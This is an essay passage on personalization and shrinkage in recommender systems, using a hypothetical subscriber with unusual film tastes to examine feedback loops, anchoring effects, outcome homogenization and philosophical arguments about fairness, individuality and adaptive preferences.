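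Some of the Indian writers may have accepted Western phrasing to save time, while others may have thought it was better English. Researchers could separate these explanations by making some suggestions harder to edit than others and asking the writers afterward which version they preferred. Castro and colleagues cite Bhat and colleagues (2023), who found that people may use an AI's suggestions even when they disagree with them overall. This is closer to settling, because those writers kept text that did not match their views.

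Researchers could test the model more directly by measuring each person's preferences before they use the AI. They could then vary the effort needed to correct the default and check whether moderately unusual people get the worst matches, as the model predicts.

### How choices from a list become misleading data

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated the second route in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They created communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed, so any change in behaviour had to come from what the users saw and chose.

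At each step, ten new items appeared and every user chose one they had not used before. Their choice depended on how much they expected to enjoy an item and on its position in their list. In the model's scoring, the tenth item had to appeal about 6.3 times as much as the first to be equally likely to be chosen. Users knew, on average, 98 per cent of what they would enjoy, but they still favoured items near the top.

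The researchers tested whether several recommenders produced more overlap between users' choices than an ideal service that ranked items by each user's true enjoyment. They paired each user with the user whom the recommender considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had used by the number at least one had used. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

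When the researchers trained a recommender only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained it at every step on all the choices users had made, overlap kept rising without a corresponding gain in enjoyment. This happened with every recommender except one that recommended at random.

Randomly chosen pairs of users also became more alike than they did under the ideal service. The effect was largest when everyone got the most popular items and smallest when the recommender matched descriptions of items to each user. It was in between for matrix factorization and for a method that used each person's social connections.

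Users who lost more enjoyment, relative to the ideal service, generally had more overlap with their nearest neighbour. This fits the idea that people whose tastes the model represents badly end up choosing what other people choose. But Chaney and colleagues sorted these users by lost enjoyment, not by how uncommon their tastes were, so the result doesn't show that uncommon tastes caused the loss.

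This feedback can strengthen shrinkage. Suppose Ruth's true value is 2, the population mean is 0 and the service uses only recent behaviour, so that B stays at 0.5. If her behaviour reflected only her own taste, the service's estimate would average 1. But if her behaviour lies halfway between her own taste and what the service serves her, a service that starts her at 0 will find that her behaviour averages 1 and estimate 0.5. It then serves her films that match this estimate, her behaviour averages 1.25 and the estimate rises to 0.63. The estimate eventually settles at 0.67 instead of 1.

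The feedback has lowered the estimate from a half to a third of her true value, although her taste has not changed. Without shrinkage (B = 0), the feedback in this example would cause no lasting error. Her behaviour in each round would be closer to her own taste than the films the service had just shown her, so the estimate would climb to 2. With shrinkage, each new estimate is only half as far from the population mean as the behaviour behind it, so the estimate settles well short of 2.

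A service can reduce the problem by recording what it showed people as well as what they chose. If Ruth picks a popular film from a page of twenty popular films, her choice is weak evidence of whether she would have preferred a slow drama. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting observations to account for this kind of influence could both raise enjoyment and reduce overlap.

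### Displayed ratings that shift people's own

Many services show people a predicted rating before asking for their own. Cosley, Lam and colleagues, in *Is seeing believing?* (2003), tested whether such predictions affect the ratings people give. They asked users of a film recommender to rate films they had rated before. Users who saw no prediction gave much the same ratings as the first time. When the researchers showed a prediction one point above or below a user's original rating, the new rating tended to move toward the prediction.

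These users were judging films from memory, so they may have used the prediction as a clue to what they had once thought. Three later laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), avoided this problem. In the first two, people rated a television programme right after watching it, and their ratings still moved toward the one the system had displayed. In the third, researchers showed each participant ratings that had been shifted by varying amounts, and the effect grew in proportion to the shift.

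The effect depended on how reliable people believed the recommender to be, so it can't be explained only by people starting from the number on the screen when choosing their own, without liking the programme any more or less. *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk abstract from ERIM, a management research institute in Rotterdam, describes related studies in which displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay.

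These experiments show that a service can influence what people say they like, and even what they will pay. They are weaker evidence that people come to want what they are served, because the effects appeared soon after people saw a recommendation. If Ruth gives a film four stars instead of three because of a prediction, she may still not want to watch another like it. A stronger test would be to wait several weeks, remove the predictions and see what she chooses.

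Jakesch and colleagues (2023), cited by Castro and colleagues, found that writing with a language model that favoured one opinion could shift people's own views as well as the opinions they wrote down. This would move people toward the majority view only if the model favoured that view.

The same caution applies to displayed ratings. When researchers deliberately raised or lowered them, people's own ratings moved in the same direction. This effect pushes people toward conformity when the displayed prediction is close to the average, which shrinkage makes more likely for someone with a short record.

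Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Ruth would give a typical slow drama 4.5 stars, but the service has only one rating from her and predicts 3.7. If seeing the prediction moves her rating a quarter of the way toward it, she reports 4.3. The service's measured error falls from 0.8 to 0.6 stars even though its prediction is no better. The service also stores a rating that makes her taste look more ordinary than it is. Cosley and colleagues raised the related concern that ratings influenced by recommendations may be less useful for recommending things to other people.

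Ruth may have some protection if she notices that the predictions are often wrong for her. People responded to a system according to how reliable they thought it was, so those with uncommon tastes might learn to ignore it, though a newcomer has had little chance to learn this.

### When personalization makes people less alike

A large field experiment found a difference in the opposite direction from the results so far, which might suggest that recommenders always make people more alike. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed data on 852,937 paying users of the music service Spotify in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on it. For two weeks in 2019, each user's home screen included a row of ten podcasts to try.

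Spotify randomly assigned users to one of two versions of its podcast recommendations. One group saw the podcasts that were most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. The other saw podcasts that a neural network chose based on their music listening and demographic details. The second group started with no podcast history, but their music listening already gave Spotify some evidence about them.

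Personalized recommendations raised the average number of podcast streams per user by 28.9 per cent, mainly because more people tried a podcast. They also made the mix of podcast categories differ about 6 per cent more between users.

At the same time, the variety within each person's listening was 11.5 per cent lower. Suppose one version leads everyone to split their time between news and comedy, while the other leads half to listen only to news and half only to comedy. Each person's listening is narrower under the second version, but people differ more from one another.

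The 11.5 per cent figure covers only people who streamed at least one podcast. Personalization led more people to stream one, and these additional listeners may have had narrower interests to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore don't treat the figure as a measure of how the recommendations changed any given person. The results also concern 13 broad categories, so they don't show whether two people who both listen to true crime follow the same famous programme or two obscure ones.

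This experiment doesn't conflict with the mathematics of shrinkage, because the comparison was with lists of popular podcasts, not with a service that knew exactly what each person wanted. In the worked example with one rating per person, the shrunken estimates had only a fifth of the variance of people's tastes. A service that followed those estimates closely would vary much less from person to person than their tastes do, but more than a service that treated everyone as average.

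The popular lists in the experiment varied a little by gender, age and country, so in effect they pulled each person all the way to the average of a demographic group. The personalized lists allowed for differences within those groups, and unsurprisingly, people's listening differed more with them. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, recommending popular items also made randomly paired users most alike. Matrix factorization made them less alike, and the ideal service made them less alike still.

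Removing personalization because it relies on other people's data could therefore leave unusual people with an even more uniform service. But the 6 per cent increase is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from people with uncommon tastes, or whether they found the podcasts they would have liked best.

The result may also depend on what the personalized service replaces. Holtz and colleagues contrast their findings with a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019). In that experiment, introducing a recommender reduced variety across users as a whole, but individuals' own variety stayed the same or rose. Holtz and colleagues suggest the results differ because the two experiments used different measures, algorithms and settings.

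## Whether unusual people can complain of a rule that is best on average

Suppose Ruth complains to the film service that it keeps recommending films she doesn't want. The company could reply with a short argument:

1. The service used the best estimate of her tastes that its evidence allowed.
2. Acting on the best available estimate wrongs nobody.
3. Ruth was therefore unlucky, but the company did not wrong her.

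The company could add that Ruth would have chosen shrinkage herself if she had not known whether her tastes were common or rare. Without that knowledge, every subscriber faces the same odds, and shrinkage cuts the expected error after one rating to a fifth of the raw estimate's. A subscriber who then does badly under the rule is like someone who took a good bet and lost.

The argument is a good defence of the estimate, but a weaker defence of what the company does before and after making it.

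### Adding up errors across people

The shrunken estimate is best by a measure that adds up errors across people, so small improvements for many subscribers can outweigh a large error for Ruth.

The sum also leaves out who bears the errors. Suppose a thousand subscribers each visit ten times, and 100 of them need the slow-drama page. A service that shows everyone the popular page makes 1,000 mistakes. A faulty service that gives each subscriber the wrong page on one random visit in ten also makes about 1,000. Judged by the total, the two are equally good, but the first fails the same 100 people on every visit.

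A designer who wanted to protect unusual people could judge rules by the highest expected error that anyone faces, which favours the raw estimate. But for newcomers, using the raw estimate would greatly increase the average error to protect the very few people whom shrinkage hurts, and hardly anyone would want that trade-off in film recommendations.

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) take a more moderate view of averages. They note that most algorithms minimise an average error in training, and that developers then judge them by accuracy, which is another average. They object to treating a good average as proof that a rule suits a particular person, but they don't want to abandon averages.

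The company's first claim also treats the evidence as fixed, although the company partly chose it. It decided what to ask at sign-up, how often to try something unexpected and whether its model would keep the tastes of small groups. An estimate can be the best that the evidence allows even when the company could easily have had better evidence.

### Choosing without knowing one's own tastes

The economist John Harsanyi defended maximising average welfare by appealing to what people would choose if they didn't know their own position. The philosopher John Rawls used the same kind of appeal to defend arrangements that do the most for the worst-off, though he had the basic institutions of a society in mind. Much less is at stake on a film page, so someone who doesn't know their own tastes has little reason to be as cautious as Rawls's choosers.

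A bigger difficulty is that many real subscribers know their tastes are unusual, even if they can't say by how much. The table gives the expected squared error under shrinkage for people who know only roughly how far they are from the average. It uses the earlier worked example, with tastes that follow a bell curve.

| What the person knows | After one rating | After four | After sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
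| Nothing about how unusual they are | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| They are in the more unusual half | 1.35 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| They are in the most unusual quarter | 2.01 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| They are in the most unusual tenth | 2.97 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Raw estimate, for anyone | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

After one rating, even people who know they are in the most unusual tenth should prefer shrinkage. After four ratings, they should prefer the raw estimate, and after sixteen, people in the most unusual quarter should too. The argument that unusual people would consent to shrinkage is therefore strongest for newcomers and weakens as ratings accumulate, although by then the choice between the two estimates matters less.

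The company might answer that people should set aside what they know about themselves, since otherwise everyone would vote for whatever rule suits them. That is a fair demand when people are dividing up something scarce, but it is strange here because Ruth would be setting aside the information about her tastes that the service needs. If she could pass it on, the service could do better for her than either rule in the table.

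People who didn't know whether they would turn out to be unusual would want shrinkage as the starting point, along with an easy way to tell the service if they did. A company that offers shrinkage without such a way can't claim that everyone would have agreed to it.

### Compared with what?

Suppose Ruth's tastes are two standard deviations from the average and she has given one rating. The company can say that shrinkage helped her, because the raw estimate would have been even less accurate, but Ruth can answer that she still gets far worse service than a typical subscriber.

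According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people regard fairness as comparative, which would make Ruth's comparison the relevant one. But using the raw estimate would close the gap only by making the service worse for both Ruth and typical subscribers. She can reasonably object to the gap without wanting it closed that way.

The company's comparison is too favorable to its own method, because no competent designer would rely on the raw estimate from a single rating.

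It makes more sense to compare Ruth's service with the best the company could have given her at a reasonable cost. In the earlier example with two pages, asking people in her position which page they prefer would prevent many wrong pages. Compared with that option, Ruth has lost something, and we can ask how much it would have cost to prevent the loss. The gap between her service and a typical subscriber's still matters because it suggests where the company should look for improvements.

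After a few more ratings, the raw estimate would be slightly better for her too, so any of these comparisons would then give her grounds to complain.

### A right to be an exception

In ordinary life, acting on a sound generalization usually wrongs nobody. Cen and Raghavan give the example of landlords who ban pets because tenants with pets cause more damage on average. The law allows this, though many pets do no harm.

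Decision-makers tend to presume that an accurate rule fits the person in front of them, which leaves that person to show that it doesn't. Cen and Raghavan argue that when the risk of serious harm is high, a decision-maker should instead presume that the person is an exception, and may impose the harm only after taking due care to rule that out. When the risk is low, they consider a cursory check enough.

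Their model is criminal sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender's character and record before imposing such a severe punishment.

How much care is due depends on three factors:

- **Individualization** means giving the rule more relevant information about the person. This has limits. If a medical program makes predictions from similar past patients, each detail it adds about a patient leaves fewer patients who match, so the prediction can become less certain. A recommender that looks for subscribers like Ruth has the same problem.
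- **Uncertainty** comes in two forms. More evidence can reduce the epistemic kind, such as doubt about whether Ruth loves slow dramas. It can't reduce the aleatoric kind, which comes from chance, such as whether she will be in the mood for one next Friday.
- **Harm** determines how much individualization and certainty a decision-maker needs. Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the prediction used everything knowable at birth, it would be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

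The newborn case is a counterexample to the claim that acting on the best available estimate wrongs nobody. Even if the estimate is the best anyone could make, acting on it would be a terrible wrong.

A defender of averages can partly answer this objection without appealing to rights. A designer can count some mistakes as worse than others, as in the two-page example, and giving wrongful confinement enough weight would rule out locking up the newborn.

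The right mainly adds a duty to justify the decision to the person it affects. Cen and Raghavan consider a rule that decides by tossing a coin. Relying on it in a high-stakes case would violate someone's right even if the coin happened to give the correct answer. But a careful decision-maker can make a mistake without violating anyone's right. So to establish a violation, Ruth would have to show that the company took too little care over whether its rule suited her. A list of bad recommendations would not be enough.

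A Wisconsin court consulted a risk score calculated by a secret method when it sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. He challenged its use, partly because the score took his gender into account. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge, reasoning that including gender made the tool more accurate and that Loomis could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan argue that accuracy across many defendants doesn't show that the tool suited Loomis, and that the court put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

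### From bail to film recommendations

By Cen and Raghavan's own standard, a page of films calls for only cursory consideration. Their argument would be hard to apply there even if the stakes were higher. A judge who is unsure about a defendant can grant bail, the less harmful option, but a home page has no obviously cautious option. Presuming that Ruth is an exception doesn't help either, because there are many ways to be one. She might love slow dramas, wrestling or silent comedies.

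Mistakes about films are also easier to discover. A defendant whom the judge keeps in jail can't prove that he would have turned up for trial, but Ruth can show that a recommendation was wrong by rejecting it and choosing something else. For services like this, it seems better to let the company act on its estimate and require it to notice and correct its mistakes quickly.

The same statistics apply when software chooses lessons for a pupil or gives advice about money or medicine. In these cases, a person may act on a single answer and never learn that it was wrong for them. The complaint is much stronger here because the stakes are high.

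A company could correctly reply that high stakes are a reason to use the most accurate estimate, and so to shrink. But it still has to decide what to do with that estimate. A program that gives medical advice can shrink its estimate of how a patient will react to a drug and still ask about earlier reactions, or send the patient to a doctor, before recommending a dose.

Small harms can also add up. A company that judges each page separately will find the harm from each one trivial, even for someone who gets poor recommendations for ten years. Cen and Raghavan want to prevent repeated harm as well as irreparable harm, but they leave it to others to measure harm.

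Legal systems often respond to automated mistakes by giving people a right to human review. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This might be true for unusual people too. The right to be an exception doesn't depend on human review, since a program can also take account of uncertainty and ask for more information.

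Designers can write exceptions into a rule. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a study by Kiviat, Greene and Yoon found that the software landlords use to screen tenants made exceptions for some applicants with disqualifying pasts, and did so systematically instead of case by case. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kiviat asks who gets left out because their circumstances were too rare for a room of executives to anticipate. Atypical people are the most likely to be left out this way, so built-in exceptions help them less than a way to speak up for themselves would.

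### Treating people as individuals

A more familiar complaint is that the system judged someone by what other people are like. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, describes an experiment on how people react to automated decisions. One participant thought it unfair to refuse a man a loan by comparing him with earlier borrowers, because "He isn't the same person." *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children and urges an employer not to judge her by her group.

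A ban on all such judgments would be too broad. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store, sees an adult in uniform and expects that person to help. The child relies on a generalization about people in uniform and does nothing wrong. Philosophers who want to keep the principle have therefore tried to narrow it.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that we treat someone as an individual if, and only if, all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistical information, informs how we treat them. By his test, we treat Ruth as an individual if we use shrinkage but not if we use the raw estimate, because the raw estimate ignores other people's tastes, which are relevant to what her two ratings mean. This version of the principle therefore doesn't support objecting to shrinkage because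 it uses data about other people.

The test does count against some recommenders. The matrix factorization model in the study of data minimization made little use of people's own ratings when it ranked films. A model that drops the tastes of small groups also leaves relevant information unused. If Ruth could answer a useful question in five seconds, her answer is arguably "reasonably available", even if the company never asked for it.

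Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, agrees that the principle doesn't forbid generalizing, and he bases the principle on respect for people's autonomy. As Beeghly describes his view, anyone who judges Ruth must give reasonable weight to relevant, reasonably available evidence of how she has shaped her life through her own choices. They also must not judge her choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them.

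The weight in the formula, 1 − B, is plausibly the reasonable one for a rating, which is a noisy sign of what Ruth likes. It is much less plausible for an instruction. Suppose she tells the service to stop showing her blockbusters, and the software treats this as one more observation to average with what most subscribers want. It then goes on showing her some blockbusters, overriding a decision that was hers to make. The AI in the model by Castro and colleagues treats all messages as observations to average. Eidelson's account gives a reason to treat an instruction differently from a rating, even when following the instruction makes the service's predictions worse.

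Beeghly argues that neither account can explain when judging people by their group is wrong. She imagines a man on a bus who sees gay protesters and thinks of them as degenerates. If he grew up in a closed sect and can't get off the bus, he may have no better information available, so he can meet the conditions of both accounts and still wrong the protesters. A company that recommends films can benefit from its own ignorance in a milder way. If it never shows or asks about obscure films, it will know little about who likes them, and it can then truthfully say that it used everything it knew.

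Beeghly also points out that someone can ignore available information about a cup in her cupboard without doing anything wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen's test therefore doesn't explain why using all the information matters when the subject is a person. For that we need some further value, such as respect.

The usual technical answer to complaints like these is to collect more data until the system recognizes the exceptions. Binns thinks this appeals to people because it makes justice and accuracy the same goal, but he points out that the data may never exist. A bank has no repayment records for people it refused loans. Even with full records of everyone else, the next person with the same features might act differently. So if the company used all the available data about Ruth, she has one less ground for complaint, but she could still object that it should have had more data or that it didn't listen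 when she told it what she wanted.

### The same person failing everywhere

Nearly all of Ruth's expected error after one rating is bias, which counts against the company's conclusion that she had been unlucky. The bias is in the same direction for everyone with her tastes, and it will recur at the next service that starts from the same average.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) discusses the concern that the same people may lose out in many separate allocations, which Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman called systemic exclusion in 2022. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call a similar pattern outcome homogenization and measure it like this:

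homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

The measure is 1 if the systems' failures are unrelated. Suppose three systems each fail one person in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will fail one person in a thousand. If they fail the same people, all three will fail one person in ten, and the measure is 100.

The two-page example shows how a shared starting point can produce this pattern. Suppose three film services share no data. Each observes every subscriber four times and knows that one in ten needs the slow-drama page.

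| Three services, four observations per subscriber | People per 1,000 who get the wrong page from all three | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|
| If mistakes were unrelated | Fewer than 1 | 1 |
| Separate observations, same prior | 52 | 68 |
| Same observations, same prior | 91 | 120 |

In the middle row, almost all of the 52 people need slow dramas, so competition among several services helps them less than one might expect. A specialist service would help more, because it would take its prior from subscribers who like such films.

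Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data makes the problem worse. They trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone in US census data had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models in a set either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different records drawn from the same source.

Across three datasets and four types of model, using the same records generally made all the models more likely to be wrong about the same person. The models' ordinary error rates were almost identical whether or not they used the same records, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. In the census data, the effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison of groups could also miss it.

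Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared one, the opposite of what the researchers expected. These failures were all wrong predictions in stored data, so the experiments don't show how often real lenders or employers turn away the same person.

Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people will fail everywhere for good reasons. If there are more applicants than jobs, some applicants won't get one. Scarcity is a weaker excuse for a film service, since recommending a slow drama to Ruth doesn't take it away from anyone else. But her loss also matters much less than the loss of a job.

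*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Each company could also say that it did the best it could with its own data and isn't responsible for what the others do. Ruth's complaint may still stand, but it may belong with a regulator or the whole industry more than with any one company.

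One possible remedy is for each company to choose at random among several equally accurate models, so that the same people don't always bear the mistakes. This would help people whom some of the models serve well, but it would do little for Ruth if every model started from the same prior and needed the same evidence to move away from it.

### Unused alternatives and withheld data

The complaint is stronger if the company had an affordable alternative and didn't use it. Cen and Raghavan build this into a procedure for challenging decisions, which they adapt from US employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision-maker paid too little attention to harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision-maker can answer that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The person can still win by proposing an alternative that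 avoids both problems.

A film company might object that helping people like Ruth burdens everyone else. That is a good objection to questioning every newcomer about slow dramas, but a poor one to asking only when the company is unsure, or to adding a button that lets people correct its guess. If the company advertises its recommendations as personal, Ruth can also complain that it hasn't delivered what it sold her.

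Ruth's complaint is weaker if she chose to withhold data. Cen and Raghavan want to protect people who are exceptions through no fault of their own. If Ruth deletes her viewing history, the company can fairly say that it had no reasonable way to know what she had watched.

But privacy reduces accuracy more for some people than for others. In the worked example, the expected squared error is zero for a subscriber with exactly average tastes who withholds everything, and 4 for Ruth if she does the same.

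The company didn't create that difference, but it decides how much people must reveal to get decent service. If one answer about slow dramas would fix most of Ruth's page, the company can't reasonably insist on her full viewing history. But she has little left to complain about if she won't answer even that one question.

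## Whether pressure to conform is a harm apart from worse service

So far, Ruth has complained that the service shows her films she doesn't want. She might also complain that it is making her more like everyone else, and that this would be bad even if she came to enjoy every film on her page. The company could answer that this is the same complaint, because she has nothing to complain about if she enjoys the films it shows her.

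### What would make the harm distinct

Let the quality of service be how closely the things a person gets match their interests. Pressure to conform is then a distinct harm if at least one of these claims is true:

- It can harm a person without any loss in the quality of service.
- Of two equal losses in quality, one is worse because it pushes the person toward the majority.

Four cases test these claims. Each keeps something constant that usually varies along with the pressure.

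| Case | What stays the same | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two services make equally large errors about an atypical person, one at random and one always toward the majority | The size of each error | Whether the direction of the errors matters |
| A service pulls someone toward a minority taste | The size and steadiness of the pull | Whether it matters that the pull is toward the majority |
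| Someone adapts until they like the default | The default itself | Whether a person can lose something while liking what they get |
| An informed person asks for what most people choose | The popular films on the page | Whether ending up like the majority is bad in itself |

### Equal errors, at random or toward the majority

Suppose Ruth's taste for slow dramas is 2 standard deviations above the average. On each visit, one service is equally likely to give her pages suited to someone at 1 or to someone at 3. Another always gives her pages suited to someone at 1. The squared error is 1 on every visit with either service.

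Over many visits, though, the first service's random errors partly cancel, so the average of ten of its pages is typically about 0.3 from Ruth's taste, while the second service's average is still 1 away. If Ruth cares about the mix of films she sees in a month, the second service is worse, and comparing single pages would miss this.

Steady errors could also change her taste. In the next table, her taste moves 5 per cent of the way toward each page she sees, an assumption made only for illustration. The table also includes a third service whose pages are always too slow for her.

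| Pages Ruth gets | Squared error against her original taste | Her taste after 50 visits | Squared error against her taste by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, at random | 1 | 2 on average | 1.03 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| Always 3 | 1 | 2.92 | 0.01 |

The random pages leave her taste roughly where it was. The pages at 1 move it almost all the way to 1, and the company's measured error almost disappears, even though the company has not changed any pages. Real people may adapt much less. The experiments on displayed ratings showed that it is easier to shift what people say they like than to show a lasting change in what they want.

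Someone who believes in a distinct harm can say that the steady service did something to Ruth that the random one didn't. A sceptic can reply that both effects are ordinary errors if we measure them over a long enough period and against her original taste. The last row supports the sceptic, because pages that are always too slow change Ruth just as much. The first two services differ in both the steadiness and the direction of their errors, and the steadiness alone can explain their different effects on her.

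### A pull toward a minority taste

The service whose pages are always at 3 could have started among lovers of very slow films, with tastes around 4 on the same scale. If it takes its prior from them and weights it equally with Ruth's own record, it will on average place her at 3. She then gets films too slow for her, has to correct the service as often as before and may pick up habits she wouldn't have chosen. If nothing else in her life were different, it is hard to see why a pull of the same size toward popular films would be worse for her.

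In practice, a pull toward the majority is harder to escape than a pull toward a minority taste. Ruth will still come across popular films everywhere else if one service nudges her toward very slow ones. But if it nudges her toward popular films, other services that start from the same average will probably do the same, and so will advertisements and friends. This depends on her surroundings, though. If her family collected silent films, the pull she could not escape might be toward a minority taste.

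Pulling everyone toward a fixed point reduces variety by the same amount whether or not that point matches the majority's taste. If everyone's page lies halfway between their own taste and the point, the variance of the pages is a quarter of the variance of tastes. The point's location does affect how well the pages fit. If tastes have a variance of 1, the pages miss them by an average squared distance of 0.25 when the point is the average taste, and 1.25 when it is 2 standard deviations from the average. For any given strength of pull, this error is smallest when the point is the average.

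Castro and colleagues find something similar when an AI leans slightly to one side of the population, such as the political left or right. The bias hardly changes how well off users are overall, but it shifts what they produce, even when they try to correct it. For example, if the AI's default moves by 0.1 standard deviations and the same people still accept it, their work moves by 0.1 too. That brings it closer to what about half of them want and further from what the rest want, so the average squared mismatch rises by only 0.01. A company that measured only service quality would barely notice that it had shifted everyone's work in the same direction.

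Both sides should therefore give up the idea that being pulled toward the majority's taste is worse for a person than being pulled toward any other taste. Those who consider pressure to conform a separate harm can still object to steady pressure of any kind, and add that unusual people most often face pressure toward the majority.

### A person who comes to like the default

In the second row of the table, Ruth ends up liking pages that she didn't want when she joined. Whether she has lost anything depends on which interests count. The service is good judged by what she wants now, but as bad as ever judged by what she wanted at first. If some films are better for her regardless of what she wants, the answer depends on which films those are.

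The standard used to judge the pages affects the argument that conformity is a separate harm. Someone who judges them by Ruth's old tastes finds a loss of quality and can't count that loss again as a harm from conformity. To show a harm without any loss of quality, one has to accept that the pages now suit her and find something else wrong.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to what they can get. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only his wants count, he loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

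The preface to a later edition of Elster's book describes two objections to treating satisfied wants as enough. One is that the fox would have done better if someone had given him the grapes. The other is that if people adapted to everything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Likewise, if Ruth would come to like any page the film service showed her for long enough, the company couldn't use her ratings after a year to work out which page it should have given her.

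Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, also holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her political proposals start from a list of central human capabilities, many of which people in the past preferred not to grant to women. This standard doesn't change when people adapt. It works well for judging software that steers a girl away from an education, but the list is unlikely to include watching slow dramas, so the argument about films has to rest on how Ruth's tastes changed.

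Changing what people want isn't always bad for them. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke argues that it sometimes seems right to satisfy people's preferences by changing the preferences instead of the facts. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) discusses whether both approaches are equally reasonable for the person concerned.

Heathwood responds to an example from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and could become one. She could instead take a pill that would permanently make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent.

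Heathwood suspects that three features of the story distort our judgment: the pill, the long-held desire and the impression that being an astronaut is the greater achievement. He removes them one by one. In his last version, a man called Riesen is choosing between white and grey paint for his house. He prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with either. Heathwood sees no reason for him to choose white at once instead of thinking longer and choosing grey.

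This is a good argument that people can change what they want without being worse off. But when Heathwood removed the pill, he also changed who or what alters the preference. Riesen's preference changes through his own thinking, whereas Ruth's changes because of a page that a company arranged. Heathwood's example therefore doesn't settle whether it matters that someone else's choices shaped what a person wants, which is what Ruth might object to.

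Pressure to conform can matter apart from worse service if it undermines autonomy, which Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. On his account, people fail to decide for themselves when their preferences have a covert explanation, meaning one that would stop being the explanation if they knew about it. The fox in Aesop's fable finds the grapes sour because he can't reach them, but he couldn't sincerely go on finding them sour for that reason if he knew it. Colburn doesn't object to every unconscious cause. People rarely decide to become hungry, for example, but they can know why they want food and still want it.

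His account divides the third case in two:

- Ruth can't easily find slow dramas, and she starts to think of them as pretentious. If she realised that she was running them down because they were hard to find, she could no longer believe her own explanation. This is a sour-grapes change.
- Ruth watches forty thrillers because they are on her page, and she learns to notice how the best ones build suspense. She can say, "The service kept showing me thrillers, and I found out what is good about them," and go on liking them. Nothing in this explanation depends on her ignorance.

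Ruth could be equally satisfied in both versions, so we can't distinguish them by her satisfaction. Someone who thinks pressure to conform is a separate harm should claim that it occurs only in the first version. A sceptic should admit that Ruth has lost something in that version that her present enjoyment doesn't show, but can still say that the loss is small when it concerns films.

### An informed request for what most people choose

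Suppose Ruth knows the catalogue well and can find slow dramas in seconds, but asks for the most popular films because she wants to talk about them with colleagues. Her page looks the same as the one she complained about, but the service hasn't pressed her and she is getting what she asked for. Neither side should see a harm here unless they think there is something wrong with watching what most people watch.

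Even the best-known defence of individuality, Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), allows for such a request. Mill calls other people's customs "presumptive evidence" of what their experience has taught them, and says these customs have some claim to a person's deference. A population prior is the same kind of evidence. Mill adds that adults should work out for themselves which parts of that experience apply to them, and Ruth has done so.

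But being informed may not be enough. Colburn discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she must obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. That wish may be a product of how few choices she had. In the same way, months of popular pages might convince Ruth that her taste is odd and she ought to get over it. She could then know the full catalogue and still ask for popular films partly because of the pressure. The fourth case is harmless only if her reason for asking is her own.

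Ruth could also decide to learn to like popular films, perhaps because her partner loves them. Elster calls this character planning, and Colburn thinks it can support a person's autonomy because they know what they are doing and why. The films and the final tastes could be the same as in the sour-grapes version, but here Ruth could give the true explanation of her tastes without undermining them.

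### Mill on individuality

Mill gives three reasons for not simply following custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be right in general but unsuitable for someone whose character or circumstances are unusual. And even when a custom suits someone, following it only because it is the custom gives them no practice in judging and choosing.

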